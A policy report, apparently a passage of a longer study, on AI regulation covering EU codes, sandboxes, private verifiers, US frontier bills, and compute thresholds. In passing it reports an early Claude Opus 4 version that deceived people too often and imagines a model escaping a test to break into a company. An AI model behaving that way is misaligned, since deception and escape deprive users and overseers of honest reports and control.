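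The code's five-day reporting deadline is of little use if the developer decides that an incident wasn't serious. The Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before developers have to report it. The AI Office could publish examples of incidents that qualify.

A bigger legal question is whether the Act covers models that a developer is still testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission insists that the duties for the most advanced models apply from the start of a model's main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted in the article, sees no consensus and describes the Act as product legislation. If a model escapes from a test and breaks into a real company, it is hard to tell whether the exemption applies,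 because nobody planned a real-world test but the damage happened in the real world.

The code may help here, because OpenAI and Anthropic promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when the risk becomes unacceptable. The AI Office can ask whether they have kept that promise. But the code creates no duties of its own, so if a court decided that the Act doesn't cover unreleased models, the Commission could hardly fine a developer for breaking it.

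The AI Office also has few people for the job. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. A panel of 60 outside experts advises the office and held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September, so the AI Office doesn't have to do all the work itself.

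Small firms can also help by reporting developers that break the rules. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for this, available to companies that build on general-purpose models. The hospital firm could use it to complain if its supplier withheld information the Act requires, without the cost of a lawsuit. However, a developer with few customers of that kind might guess who had complained.

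In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". No fine or recall had become public by the start of December, which is not surprising after four months.

### Technical standards

The code is partly a stopgap until Europe has harmonised standards, which are more precise technical standards that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a firm follows a harmonised standard, regulators must presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers, which is stronger protection than signing the code gives. For a high-risk product such as a hiring tool, a standard could specify what records to keep, how to measure accuracy and how to document the training data.

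CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies responsible, gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. The standards were due in 2025. In October of that year, the two bodies shortened their procedures in the hope of finishing the main standards by the end of 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

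Large companies have a strong presence on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias Baked In* (2025) found that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies, compared with 9% from civil society. Members' employers normally pay for their time. An engineer who spent one day a week on a standard for two years would spend about 90 working days on it. For a 40-person firm with two people working on regulation, one day a week is a tenth of their combined time, while for Microsoft it would be negligible.

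Small firms are also tempted to leave the work of setting standards to others, since a clear, cheap standard for medical AI would help a small firm's competitors as much as the firm itself. The EU funds an association, Small Business Standards, to represent small firms, and Article 62 of the AI Act requires governments to make it easier for them to take part in setting standards. Paying small firms for their time would probably help more than inviting them again, because they lack time.

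### How an AI sandbox works

Articles 57 to 63 of the AI Act offer small firms a more direct way to influence how a regulator applies the rules. Suppose the hospital firm isn't sure how much human checking its assistant needs. It could go through a sandbox in four steps:

1. **Application:** The firm applies to its national authority, alone or with the hospital. The authority should decide within three months.
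2. **Plan:** They agree in writing on what the firm will test, for how long, which risks it will watch for and what would end the trial.
3. **Supervised testing:** The firm develops and tries the assistant while the authority gives guidance. If a serious risk appears and the firm can't reduce it, the authority can stop the trial.
4. **Exit report:** The authority describes what the firm did, what it found and what both sides learned.

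Small firms that meet the entry conditions get priority, and they pay nothing unless the authority has exceptional costs. The bodies that later check the assistant must take the exit report into account favourably, which could shorten approval, but the report isn't a licence to sell the assistant. It becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree, so other small firms may never learn from it.

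A firm that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith won't be fined for breaking the AI Act during the trial. It remains liable for harm, so it still needs insurance. If the assistant recommends ten times the right dose and a patient is injured, the patient can sue the firm. This division is sensible because it gives the firm room to make honest mistakes about the rules, while the patient, who had no say in the experiment, keeps the right to compensation.

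Article 59 lets firms in a sandbox reuse some personal data for projects in the public interest, such as health care, if anonymous data isn't sufficient. They must keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete it afterwards. Articles 60 and 61 allow some real-world tests outside a sandbox. The firm needs an approved plan and usually the participants' informed consent. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more. Article 63 simplifies quality-management paperwork for the smallest firms.

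### Which sandboxes operate

Each EU country originally had to have at least one AI sandbox running, alone or with other countries, by 2 August 2026. The law that postponed the high-risk rules also moved this deadline to August 2027.

Spain created a pilot sandbox by royal decree in 2023 and chose 12 high-risk systems for it in April 2025, from fields such as health, employment and essential services. In December 2025, it published 16 guides based on the work. The guides may do more good than the sandbox places, because any firm can read them. Denmark and Luxembourg opened AI sandboxes in 2024, but their data protection authorities lead them and concentrate on privacy law. Germany simulated a sandbox with real companies in 2025 to find out how a permanent one should work.

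The delays weaken the case for applying soon. The high-risk duties for medical products won't bind the hospital firm until August 2028, and an authority may be reluctant to advise on standards that don't exist yet. But a firm that learns in 2027 that its assistant needs a different way of showing doctors its sources can change the design cheaply, whereas two years later it might have to change a product that 50 hospitals already use.

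In November 2025, the Commission also proposed an EU-level sandbox that the AI Office would run, mainly for systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. Under those terms, OpenAI could apply with ChatGPT, but the 40-person firm couldn't because it uses another company's model.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology regulator began a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from ten industries, including banking and health care. Each pair identified what could go wrong in a particular product and then tested for it.

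The pilot's report, published in May 2025, found that deciding what to test was often harder than running the tests. Few participants had suitable test data, so the testers had to create some, and they often needed to examine the steps inside a product as well as its final answers. Many used another AI model to grade the answers, which is cheap but needs people to check the grader. The hospital firm would face all these problems. It couldn't learn from a developer's general safety score whether its assistant had retrieved the wrong patient's record before giving an otherwise sensible answer.

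Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing sandbox in July 2025. Unlike in the EU's version, private testers do most of the work and participants aren't protected from fines. That makes the sandbox faster to set up, but participants learn more about their products' faults than about how a regulator will treat those faults. The published results mostly describe lessons, so they don't show whether the 17 products became safer.

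### What sandboxes have achieved

The best measurements of sandboxes' effects come from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known regulatory sandbox in 2016. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), a study by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements, found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering it than comparable firms that hadn't entered. Their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%, so a firm with a 20% chance would instead have a 30% chance.

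Investors plausibly find a firm less risky once a regulator has examined it, and the firm spends less on working out the rules. Both effects could apply to AI. An investor would find it easier to assess a hospital start-up with a favourable exit report from a sandbox than one that could offer only its own claims.

But the regulator chose which firms to admit, accepting 50 of the 146 that applied in the first two rounds. It looked for real innovation and a benefit to consumers. Suppose 40% of promising firms and 20% of weak ones would find investors without help. If the regulator admits the promising firms and rejects the weak ones, the admitted firms will raise money twice as often even if the sandbox has no effect.

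Cornelli and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing firms in early groups with firms that entered later, since both passed the selection. They also compare participants with similar firms that never entered, and the results still hold. Neither comparison removes the problem completely. Firms may apply just when their product is ready, which is also when investors become interested, and the regulator sees things about a firm that aren't in the data.

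Money raised is also a poor measure of safety. Investors care whether a product will sell, and an AI medical assistant can sell well for years while giving a few patients dangerous advice. The extra capital could even help a faulty product spread faster. To find out whether a sandbox makes AI safer, a regulator would have to track the products that went through it and compare them with similar products that didn't.

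A lottery would make that comparison much fairer. If 60 suitable firms applied for 30 places, the authority could choose 30 at random and then give all 60 firms' products the same test a year later. Serious accidents would probably be too rare to show a difference between such small groups, but mistakes in answering questions about drug doses, counted per 1,000 questions, might be common enough. The losing firms would have a reason to cooperate if the authority offered them priority in the next round.

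## Private verifiers and industry self-regulators under public supervision

Codes and sandboxes depend on a regulator's small staff. A government could instead decide what result it wants and license private bodies to check whether developers achieve it. This could bring far more people and money into testing, but developers would usually choose and pay the bodies that check them.

### Regulatory markets, step by step

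Hadfield and Clark call this design a regulatory market in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which builds on an earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies the design would regulate. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments are too slow at turning their goals into technical rules. They say private standards bodies are fast enough, but voters can't hold them to account for decisions such as how much discrimination to accept from a hiring tool.

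For a danger such as biological weapons, the market would work like this:

1. The government states the outcome it wants, such as high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make certain toxins. It also sets a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed testing company.
2. Testing companies apply for licences, and a group of experts judges whether their methods are good enough.
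3. Each developer chooses a licensed company and pays its fee. It can later switch to another.
4. The testing company examines the model. It can also impose requirements or collect fines if the government has authorised it to.
5. The experts keep checking the testing companies. If one performs badly, the government can add conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

The testing companies compete on price and efficiency. Requiring all of them to achieve the same outcome is meant to stop them from competing on leniency, but that works only if the government can measure the outcome. It can count crashes by driverless cars, but a poor tester of biological risks might win customers by being lenient and keep its licence for years because nobody attempted an attack. One remedy would be to give every testing company the same model with 20 hidden weaknesses. A company that found five when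 its rivals found 15 would have to justify keeping its licence.

Hadfield and Clark also want enough competition that the government can realistically revoke a licence, and they suggest limiting each company's share of the market. But there are few frontier developers. If three testing companies served six developers, each testing company would have two customers on average, and losing one could cost it half its income.

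### Why a bounty can fail

A government could also pay private regulators for good work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to study how it should do so. In the model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing. In the main example, a high-quality regulator spends 1 unit more than a low-quality one and has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a low-quality regulator never catches one.

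In one model, AI companies know which kind of regulator they face before they choose how to develop their systems. Skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60% risk of disaster. With a low-quality regulator, a company whose rival is unsafe has a payoff of 30 if it is also unsafe and −1 if it is safe. With a high-quality regulator, its payoff is 39 if it is safe and at most about 25 if it is unsafe. Good testing can therefore change whether companies choose to develop AI safely.

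The government can spend 1.2 on a regulator for each company the regulator oversees. It can pay a bounty when the regulator catches an unsafe company, or it can offer what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, which pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that miss an unsafe company. The table shows what the regulator earns.

| What companies do | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
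|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always develop safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never develop safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Develop safely only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a bounty, the high-quality regulator always does worse. Raising the bounty to 2 would let it earn 0.2 while companies were unsafe, but once they responded by developing safely, it would have nobody left to catch. It would then stop investing, and the companies would become unsafe again. A bounty also gives regulators a reason to exaggerate faults.

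The vigilant incentive pays regulators for deterrence even when there are no unsafe companies to catch, so investing is worthwhile in the last row. It doesn't completely remove the problem, because if companies become safe whatever the regulator does, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 instead of 0.2. Regulators then grow complacent, and some companies become unsafe again.

These results depend heavily on what companies and the government can detect. If companies couldn't tell good regulators from bad ones, they couldn't wait for standards to slip, and a bounty might work better. The vigilant incentive works only if the government discovers the regulators' mistakes, and the model assumes it always does. With a payment of 1.2, investing stops being worthwhile if the government finds fewer than about 83% of the missed cases. Doubling the payment lowers that threshold to about 42%. A government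 that relies on private regulators therefore still needs to build its own expertise.

The detection rate of 60% is also an assumption, and nobody knows the rate for real AI testing. Bova and colleagues find that 60% is close to the best rate in their example, because a much lower rate doesn't deter companies and a much higher one slows them down even when society would prefer them to take the risk. They also find that direct government regulation reduces risk more than the market does but causes much more unnecessary delay. This assumes that the government detects at the same rate and continues to test rigorously even where testing does no good.

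The model leaves out the fees that developers pay regulators. Bova and colleagues expect developers to pay more to regulators who are likely to judge them favourably. In the last row, an extra 0.3 in fees would be enough to make low quality the better choice for the regulator.

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

California's SB 813 calls private testers independent verification organisations. The bill came from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this kind of testing, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The bill's original version might have let a certified developer use its certificate as a defence in court, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That version stalled in 2025, and Fathom said it would change the legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). A later version would have set up a state commission with minimum and advanced standards,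 according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version of the bill on 9 September 2026. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire a verifier. A state agency has to write the criteria for choosing verifiers and the procedures for suspending or removing them by the start of 2028. Grounds for removal will include conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. Developers can pay a verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

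In a lawsuit, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If the hospital assistant injures a patient, the 40-person firm can show the court its audit, but the patient can still win. This protects patients from lax verifiers but gives the firm less reason to pay for an audit. A companion law creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expected more compulsory audits eventually.

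| Measure | Who must use a verifier | Legal protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Nobody | A court can consider the audit | Signed in September 2026 |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Nobody; the state can approve up to five verifiers for a pilot | Verification helps the company's case in a private lawsuit | Passed by the legislature, according to Fathom |
| Ohio, HB 628 | Nobody, in the draft | A court would favour a verified developer unless the other side overcame that presumption | Under discussion in committee, according to Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings |
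| FRONTIER Act (federal) | The very largest developers | Protects verifiers from most lawsuits | In a House committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* |

The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* also ordered a study of the idea, due in November 2026. A witness at the Ohio hearing expected schools and health-care buyers to be among the first to prefer verified products. A voluntary scheme could therefore become compulsory in practice for the 40-person firm if its hospital customers started asking for a certificate.

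### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's design. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. A new official in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. Each of the very largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

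At least every six months, the verifier would report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften a bad report before the department saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether the fixes were adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, rather than the verifier, could then restrict the model.

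A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This is close to a vigilant incentive, because the verifier's income depends on not missing faults. But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. A small testing company could hardly risk working on a danger that might cause billions of dollars in damage without this protection, but it also means that a careless verifier risks little more than its licence.

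The bill's weakest part is its definition of the outcome. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to weigh new medicines against the chance of an engineered virus, the kind of choice Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law. The bill could still leave those standards out while stating how much risk is unacceptable.

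The bill has sponsors from both parties, but *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said that only a different bill, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, had a chance of passing before 2027.

### Registration without a licence

In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he said that either a government agency or private organisations "authorized and inspected by the government" could do the testing. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's framework from the same month also included fines that would rise with repeated violations.

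The draft bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress would require less. Politico published it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developers they assessed could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. But they wouldn't need a licence, so the department wouldn't have to judge their methods before they started work. A developer could then choose the most lenient registered evaluator.

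Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

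The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ mainly in how the government could act, since their figures for the size of the harm are nearly the same. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue a temporary order first and defend it at a hearing afterwards. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a court. That could take too long if a model were already helping with an attack. Anthropic has a legitimate reason to want limits on government power after June's export controls, but the FRONTIER Act's temporary orders would address this better, because they would have to include reasons and would expire after 45 days.

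Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned the June proposals into legal language and didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) found this reply inadequate in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that a company that circulates a bill shows Congress what it would accept. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

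### Industries that police themselves

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the model for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Supporters of self-regulation also point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American power companies set up in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident.

| | FINRA | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 3,000 securities firms; most that deal with the public must join by law | Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant |
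| Powers | Writes rules, inspects, fines, suspends and expels | Inspects and grades plants, but can't fine or close them |
| Funding | Mainly members' fees | Members' dues |
| Public backstop | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and can overturn its penalties | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine a company or shut its plant |

FINRA relies more on legal force than on peer pressure, since a firm it expels can't normally keep selling securities to the public. Members accept this partly because one firm's fraud frightens other firms' customers, and partly because the alternative is direct regulation by the SEC. FINRA also reserves three seats on its board for small firms and one for a medium-sized firm. It can still fail badly. A 2009 review for its board found that it had missed repeated warnings about a huge fraud by the financier Allen Stanford.

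INPO relies much more on embarrassment. Its inspectors, who include staff from other power companies, grade each plant about every two years, and the heads of all the companies learn the grades at a private meeting. The industry's insurer also charges more to cover plants with poor grades. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains that this worked because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant, so each company had a strong interest in how the others behaved.

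The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of relying on embarrassment. INPO criticised its managers privately for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board for changes, and its top executives left the following year. INPO had understood the problem early, but its criticism had much more effect after the government shut the plant.

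AI developers share some of the nuclear industry's fear that one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all of them. But most power companies in the 1980s had local monopolies and could share their methods without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and one company's accident may send its customers to a rival. The AI industry also has no agreed safety grade, no common insurer and no regulator with inspectors at every site. Developers outside an industry self-regulator, including the Chinese makers of leading open-weight models, could ignore its criticism.

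Unlike FINRA, the planned AI authority would also start without a law making membership compulsory or an agency like the SEC supervising it. With only a few members, it could hardly expel one of the biggest. Giving it FINRA's powers by law would help, but a public agency would still need to make the final decisions. In 2024, a US appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't use such power unsupervised.

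### The evaluators that already exist

The best-known private evaluators began as small research groups. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI, founded METR, which measures how well models can work by themselves. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or secretly work against them. Other groups specialise in biology or hacking. Anthropic, for example, hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific in 2023 to study whether its models could help make biological weapons.

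METR has traditionally refused payment for its evaluations, though developers have given it free access to models and computing credits. Apollo has worked for developers under contract. An evaluator that refuses payment avoids one source of pressure, but it still needs access, which a developer can withdraw. Developers can also control what evaluators publish. METR disclosed in 2025 that its report on GPT-5 needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff.

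Developers sometimes publish unfavorable evaluations of their models. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people too often. Anthropic released a later version instead. The advice had no legal force, and the public learned of it only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

The evaluator METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up.

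That concern is reasonable, since a description of how to double the pace of research would be valuable to any competitor. The public version still included METR's conclusion and its separate criticism that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But because of the redactions, other researchers couldn't check whether METR had measured the wrong tasks or given AI too much of the credit. Confidence in the finding therefore depends largely on METR's reputation, and a less trusted evaluator with the same evidence would have persuaded few people.

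Who decides what to redact also matters. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The redacted evidence might help outsiders judge that distinction. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could read a verifier's full report, and the Commerce Department could review a redaction that seemed too broad. This would protect real secrets without leaving redactions entirely to the company being assessed.

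### Who pays, and who does the work

Credit-rating agencies rated risky investments for the banks that sold them and missed the danger before the 2007–8 financial crisis. AI verifiers could also be tempted to go easy on the companies that hire them. Both SB 813 and Anthropic's draft forbid payments that depend on the result, but a verifier still knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

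Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a stronger remedy with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. In the experiment, some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories cut pollution.

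The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring the risk from an AI model. Still, governments could copy most of the experiment's design by charging developers a levy, assigning verifiers from the licensed pool and repeating some of their tests. Developers would no longer choose their own verifiers, a choice Hadfield and Clark rely on to keep prices down. That loss seems acceptable because there are so few frontier developers.

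Verification costs are a bigger problem for small firms. If an audit cost $100,000, the 40-person firm would be spending half as much on it as on its AI model, while the same bill would be negligible for a frontier developer. SB 813 tells the state agency to accept audits done for similar requirements where practicable, so that firms wouldn't pay twice for the same work. Verifiers could also examine the underlying model once and share the results with everyone who builds on it. The hospital firm would then pay only for checks on its own part, such as whether the assistant retrieves the right patient's record. Hadfield and Clark's idea of licensing verifiers in several countries would similarly save money for firms that sell abroad.

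Verifiers would also have to find enough skilled evaluators. If five developers each needed two reports a year, and each report took 15 people three months, the work would occupy about 38 full-time specialists, not counting repeated tests or checks on smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act allows for this difficulty by giving the largest developers a year to hire a verifier after the government licenses the first one that can take on a customer. But if no qualified verifier applied, the requirement would never take effect.

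Hadfield and Clark expect compulsory testing to attract investors and persuade engineers to leave AI companies and start verifiers. Those engineers would know where to look for problems, but they might still own shares in a former employer, so a licence should require the engineers to sell them. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract specialised work, so a five-person biology laboratory could test one danger without applying for a full licence. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are.

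## Rules that vary with the size of the firm

Because audits and other fixed costs burden small firms most, lawmakers put the heaviest duties on a few developers and exempt most others. They have to choose which developers to cover before anyone knows which models will turn out to be dangerous, so they use criteria that are easy to measure.

### What the lines measure

Under a compute threshold, a rule applies to models trained with more than a set number of operations (FLOP). Developers can calculate how many operations a model will need before training starts, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

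A firm's revenue indicates whether it can afford to comply, but it is a poor indicator of danger, because a laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors and build a dangerous model before its first sale. The number of users indicates how far a fault could spread, but only after release. California's AI Transparency Act, which deals with labelling AI content, applies to systems with more than a million monthly users.

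Some EU rules also depend on the size of the company. A small or medium-sized firm has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The AI Act gives these firms priority in sandboxes and lower maximum fines for many breaches. It doesn't exempt them from the duties that apply to the most powerful models, so a 60-person laboratory that trains one has to meet the same requirements as Google.

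The table shows the main lines in early December 2026. Each higher tier adds to the duties of the one before.

| Law | Who is covered | Duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, usually above 10²³ FLOP | Document the model for regulators and customers, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | August 2025 |
| | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or by decision of the Commission | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | August 2025 |
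| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| | Also revenue above $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
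| | Also revenue above $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, send the state quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, disclose major owners | January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents | Not law |
| | Also, over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, register | Not law |
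| | Also, over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier | Not law |

New York's law changed the most before reaching its current form. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Amendments of 27 March 2026 adopted California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely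 with California*.

Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315. It requires outside evaluation, which California and New York both dropped, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties of this kind. An earlier draft from June put its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million and would have overridden state laws on model development for only three years, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, like the Schiff–Banks bill, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

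The state laws place duties on two tiers of developers but appear to penalize only the upper tier. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, every violation listed as leading to a penalty is one by a large frontier developer. California's penalty clause is similar. A developer with a very powerful model and revenue of $400 million therefore has to report a critical incident, but apparently faces no penalty under these laws if it doesn't.

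### Three invented firms

Alder, a frontier developer, trained its latest model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, earns $20 billion a year and has spent $15 billion on AI in three years. It exceeds every threshold in the table. If someone steals its model's weights and injures people with the model, Alder has 72 hours to report to New York (from January), 15 days to report to California, and 2 to 15 days to report to the EU's AI Office if it follows the EU code. A single federal deadline would save Alder some work, but very little relative to its size.

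Birch is a 25-person start-up that uses distillation. It collects 100 billion tokens of answers from Alder's model, which Alder's terms forbid, and adds them to other data to train a model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 5.4 × 10²³ operations. Generating the answers adds about 4 × 10²² if Alder's model uses 200 billion parameters for each token. The total is 6% of the EU's higher threshold and 0.6% of the American threshold. This total excludes the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that went into Alder's model, although much of the ability of Birch's model comes from them.

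Birch has no duties under SB 53, the amended RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act. In the EU, it has to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission could also decide that the model poses systemic risk.

New York lawmakers anticipated this problem in the RAISE Act of December 2025, which covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The act still wouldn't have covered Birch, because training it takes about 400,000 H100 hours, or $1 million at $2.50 an hour, and the law applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing in total. The definition that replaced the act's original one in March doesn't mention distillation.

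Cedar has 300 staff and revenue of $80 million. It downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it for insurance companies with 50,000 H100 hours. The fine-tuning takes less than 0.05% of the computing power used to train the original model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm usually becomes the provider of a modified model only when that share reaches one-third. Cedar would have to spend about $116 million on computing to reach it, and even then its documentation would have to cover only its own changes.

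The threshold is much lower if Cedar can't find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model. For a model with systemic risk, the guidelines then set it at a third of 10²⁵ operations, which Cedar would reach after spending about $6 million. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore make its customers responsible for a model much sooner.

American law is less clear about Cedar. The FRONTIER Act's text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". California's law uses almost the same words. Both probably mean that a developer must count its own later work on its own model. But Cedar's model took more than 10²⁶ operations in total, so a strict reading might put Cedar in the lowest tier. A rule like the EU's one-third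 guideline would settle the question.

### What compliance costs

A uniform rule would favour large companies because the cost of complying would take up a smaller share of their revenue. If, for example, a law cost every developer €2 million a year, that would be 20% of revenue for a firm that earns €10 million and 0.004% for one that earns €50 billion.

Actual estimates for the firm with €10 million are lower, but they mostly come from people with a stake in the result, and they cover high-risk products such as hiring tools rather than frontier models. The European Commission was defending its own proposal for the AI Act when its 2021 impact assessment put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, plus up to €7,500 for checking the system. A supporting study estimated that a firm without a quality-management system would pay another €193,000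 to €330,000 to set one up.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, warned the same year that a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000, or 4% of turnover. Nearly all of that would go on setting up and maintaining a quality-management system. The hospital firm probably needs such a system already under the rules for medical devices, so its extra cost would be much closer to the Commission's figure. A hiring start-up that has to build one from nothing would face a cost closer to the think tank's figure.

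Compliance costs rise more slowly than firm size. A 2019 study for California's attorney general, who was writing rules for the state's privacy law, estimated initial costs of $100,000 for a firm with 20 to 100 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. By those estimates, a firm with 40 employees would pay $2,500 per employee, and one with 10,000 would pay $200.

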